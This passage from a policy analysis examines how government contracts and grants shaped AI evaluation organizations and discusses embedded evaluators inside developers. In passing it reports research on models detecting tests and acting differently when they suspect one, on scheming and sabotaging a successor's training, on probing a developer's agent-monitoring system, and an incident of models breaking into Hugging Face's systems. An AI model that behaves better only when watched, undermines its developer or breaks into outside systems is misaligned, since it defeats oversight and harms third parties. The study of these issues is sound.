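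The table leaves out organizations that failed. For example, two people might have left their jobs in late 2023 to sell audits under a British AI law they expected, then run out of money in 2025 with no law passed and nothing published. Government demand would have drawn them in, but nobody would count them. The table also leaves out researchers who wanted to study a neglected problem but found no donor. Omitting the first group makes the demand view look weaker than it should, omitting the second does the same to the research view, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

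Evaluators' private income is hidden partly because of their contracts. According to the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with evaluators, the terms are confidential, and these would normally include the fee. An evaluator may therefore be barred from disclosing what share of its income comes from its largest customer.

Financial accounts would help show where evaluators' income came from. American non-profits file annual returns that separate government grants from other contributions and from fees for services. But a project under a fiscal sponsor does not file its own return, so Apollo's early income would be mixed with that of its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. Small British companies can leave profit and loss out of their published accounts. The simplest remedy would be for evaluators to publish what share of each year's income came from donors, governments and developers,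 without naming the customers.

The most useful records for establishing founders' motives would be the dated funding applications they sent to donors and investors before they started. If founders named governments as future customers much more often in applications written after April 2023 than in earlier ones, that would support the view that government demand drew new organizations into the work. Rejected applications would be just as useful, because they would show who wanted to start an evaluator but did not manage to.

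DSIT could settle part of the question by naming the 17 bidders that lost the £5 million contract. If five or six of them began after the institute opened and had no earlier donors, that would be stronger evidence than anything now public that government demand drew new organizations into the work.

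## Whether government money went to the research gaps

If governments bought exactly what researchers thought was missing, a founder seeking government money and one trying to fill a research gap would have started the same organization. Dates and income show who paid first, but in that case they cannot show which motive led to the founding. The two founders would have chosen differently only where governments wanted something other than what the research lacked.

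### Four gaps in the science of evaluation

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use.

One reason is that test scores can be a poor guide to harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which training language models to sound warm or empathetic raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models more often endorsed conspiracy theories or gave dangerous medical advice, for example, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

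Many benchmarks also come with little proof that they work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 8.1% concerned alignment, so these figures describe the whole field better than they describe safety tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ran five safety benchmarks on 13 open models. Results were easier to compare between benchmarks for concrete harms such as fraud than for privacy or hate speech.

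Evaluators may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Apollo, METR and the UK institute have all described this problem, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). For example, a model that fails a task without tools often succeeds with them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that results depend on how much computing power the model is allowed to use while answering.

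Even the wording of a question can make a model seem less capable than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to read transcripts and say whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For each model, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the best. Asking every model the same fixed set of questions instead gave scores up to 0.08 lower.

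The study is also good evidence that models can recognize tests. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling 413 evaluation transcripts apart from 333 transcripts of real use. A model that scores 0.89 would correctly identify the test about 89% of the time when shown one transcript of each kind. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored highest, and stronger ones have been released since.

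Recognizing a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and suspicion did not always make models careful. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the correct answer, guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid, and poured it. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo provide stronger evidence that recognizing a test changes behaviour. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

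The last gap is in measuring what models tend to do as well as what they can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the usual mathematics does not fit tendencies, because more ability makes success more likely, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model can be so cautious that it refuses harmless requests, or so reckless that it helps with dangerous ones. The paper therefore treats success as most likely when a tendency lies within an ideal band. Across six families of models, tendencies and abilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a set of test items for such research, cites an official document, the EU's Code of Practice, among the sources that recommend considering tendencies.

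The UK institute knew about these problems. Its staff provide part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and two of its researchers co-wrote *EvalDetectBench*.

### Sorting the British contracts

About £15.0 million of the UK institute's contracts clearly paid for research or evaluation. A simple way to sort them is to ask what the institute would have at the end of each contract that it did not have before:

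- Deloitte's February 2025 contract gave it more questions and grading rubrics in chemistry and biology, subjects in which it had been buying tests for a year. This was more of a known kind.
- FutureHouse's January 2024 contract gave it tests of what models could do in biology with software tools, which it had not bought before. This was a new domain.
- SaferAI's October 2025 contract gave it a review of its own risk assessment methods and no new tests. This was work on method.

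The table applies the same rule to the other contracts. An asterisk marks a doubtful case.

| Type of work | Contracts | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests of a known kind | Trail of Bits (September 2023), Pattern Labs\*, Turing Innovations, Deloitte (2024 and 2025) | £2.21m | 14.7% |
| Tests in a new domain | Trail of Bits (July 2023), Trail of Bits (safeguards)\*, Signature Science, FutureHouse, Ginkgo Bioworks, Rethink Priorities (2024)\* | £1.25m | 8.3% |
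| Work on method | Faculty (January\* and October 2024\*), Imperial College Projects\*, RAND Europe (uplift studies)\*, SaferAI | £2.32m | 15.5% |
| Unclear, or not about testing models | Faculty (2023), Gryphon Scientific, Frontier Economics, Rethink Priorities UK (2025), RAND Europe (infrastructure) | £9.23m | 61.5% |

Excluding the last row, 38% of the money went to known kinds of test, 22% to new domains and 40% to method. However, SaferAI's contract is the only certain case of work on method, and it accounts for only 1%. Faculty's first 2024 contract included a "jailbreaking pipeline", which the institute could presumably use on many models, but it also covered spear phishing, which is a subject rather than a method. Uplift studies are also hard to classify, because they address a weakness of question sets, but a study of a few models could equally count as one more test.

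The £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK matters more than any of these. DSIT described it as research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, so it could belong in any of the first three rows. Whichever row included it would then account for between 58% and 68% of the money that can be sorted.

The institute made all its purchases in new domains between July 2023 and February 2024, when there were very few tests for extreme risks. It was buying what researchers such as Shevlane and colleagues had said was missing. Pattern Labs and FutureHouse won their contracts in those months, so what they worked on can't show whether they were following the money or the problem. From mid-2024 the institute bought more tests in subjects it already covered, so an organization following the money would be expected to choose different work from one following the research gaps.

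The European and American purchases fit the rule less well, because each buyer was starting from nothing. Five of the Commission's six lots are for tests on particular subjects, though each also includes a standard procedure for assessing risks. The sixth, about 12% of the original budget, is for software to test agents. The American order to SecureBio was for tests in chemistry and biology, which Britain had been buying since January 2024.

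Counting all of the institute's £6.62 million for study participants as work on method would raise that group's share of the sorted British money from 40% to 72%. Some of the £6.62 million was for uplift studies, which address one of the four research gaps, and some was for other studies of how AI affects people. So the institute did spend money on a research gap, but it designed the studies itself and mainly paid others to recruit participants. A new evaluator with ideas about how to measure real harm therefore had little to sell it.

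### The institute's research grants

The institute also gave grants for safety research, some of it unrelated to evaluation. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants, run with the UK's research funding agency, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society from the effects of AI in areas such as health, education and critical infrastructure. The AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, distinguishes this work from making models safer by evaluating them.

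These grants were better designed than the contracts to reach people the institute didn't already know. The institute wanted to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated", and it considered choosing part of the shortlist at random. But applicants needed a job at an eligible organization, so someone who had just left a company to start an evaluator would have had to set up the new organization first. The institute planned to tell applicants in mid-December 2024 whether they had reached the final stage, too late for the money to have influenced most of the founders discussed here.

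The Challenge Fund came closer to funding evaluation. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (2025) invited experts around the world to apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on the "next generation of AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations". At $200,000 per staff-year, the figure Apollo used for planning in 2023, a grant would pay one researcher for about four to 16 months. That could support a project on how to test models, but not a new organization for long. The total funding and number of projects are unconfirmed for both programmes.

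The largest programme is the Alignment Project. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of this and Microsoft also contributed, so only part of it was public money. Dividing the whole sum among the 60 projects gives about £450,000 each, but the true average is probably lower because the institute planned a second round of grants.

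The Alignment Project weakens the claim that government steered people towards evaluation, at least for the later years. Its funding is almost twice the £15.0 million in contracts for research and evaluation, so a researcher seeking government support in early 2026 had at least as much reason to work on alignment. The two partly overlap, because the project also funds work on testing frameworks.

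The claim is better supported for 2023 and most of 2024, when the institute was buying evaluations from outsiders. Its known grants for other research came later. There was little government money then, but anyone seeking it would have chosen evaluation.

### Evaluators inside developers

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued for evaluators who work inside a developer, with access that no purchase of tests could provide. Until recently, outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo thought this was too late, because a model could cause serious harm while the developer was using it internally. It might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn by questioning the model.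 A finished model may also recognize that it is being tested.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this into four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so during internal use.
- The developer would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

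Only the second claim is about ordinary tests. To check the others, an evaluator needs training records, logs of internal use and conversations with staff.

Some evidence suggests that this access helps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

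Charnock and colleagues also take developers' objections seriously. Evaluators inside a company may see trade secrets by accident or discover wrongdoing that exposes the company to lawsuits, and both sides have to take time from other work. The researchers suggest supervision, vetting and rules agreed in advance, and note that nuclear power, banking and food production already have on-site inspections.

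Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, which Apollo announced in November 2026, gives it much less access than it wanted. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will examine all four areas. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

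Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, which has its own six-week pilot, is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office space. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce may not publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally.

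None of the descriptions of the 29 British contracts, the American order or the six European lots mentions paying for evaluators to work inside a developer. There are a few partial exceptions. SaferAI reviewed an organization's methods up close, but the organization was the UK institute, not a developer. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control, and the description of the £5 million British contract is too vague to rule out such work. A government could also have paid for it through a grant or a classified contract.

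The lack of a contract is weak evidence that governments did not want this work. The first evaluation of this kind took place in March 2026, after the period covered here. Governments also cannot buy access that a developer refuses to give. In 2023–2025, getting developers' permission was probably a bigger obstacle than money. That may change in the EU, where the Commission can now appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it.

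Apollo and METR kept studying their original subjects after British government purchases shifted to others. In 2026, Apollo was still working on deception and METR on loss of control, although there was a market for chemistry questions. One would expect this of founders who entered the field for the research problem. But both organizations had other income, and an evaluator without donors might have taken the chemistry work.

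### Why governments bought routine tests

Governments had good reasons to buy tests that researchers found unexciting. Officials responsible for national security need to know whether each new model can help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power station, if possible before its release. They also need to compare the result with the last model's, which they could not do if they paid for a new method every time. *Frontier Lag* describes the UK institute's work on trends in similar terms, with each result a snapshot and the direction of change mattering most.

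A repeatable test can still become less accurate over time, which limits this argument. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a test with a fixed allowance of computing power may miss some of the progress in newer models, which often make better use of extra computing power. If models also become better at recognizing the test, a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that they are safer or only that they behave better when they detect a test. A government that buys the same test for years therefore needs someone to keep checking the method. The UK institute's own researchers do some of this checking.

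Who decides what counts as a gap also matters. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many leading evaluators belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism donors and has close ties to the AI industry. He questions their independence, not their list of gaps, but a small group with the same funders could also overrate the importance of its own research interests. This worry applies less to the four gaps above, since the International AI Safety Report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries.

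Routine work can also support research indirectly. Suppose a small evaluator had won the £950,000 contract that went to Deloitte and had a tenth left after costs. That £95,000 would have paid one researcher for seven or eight months at $200,000 a year, without a grant application. The evaluator would also have learned what a government needs and perhaps noticed where the tests failed.

In Britain, government money mostly did not go to the research gaps, because consultancies won much of the routine work and had little reason to spend the surplus on the science of evaluation. The European Commission's contract for CBRN tests is more promising. The work is fairly routine, but the contract lasts three years and went to a group led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit.
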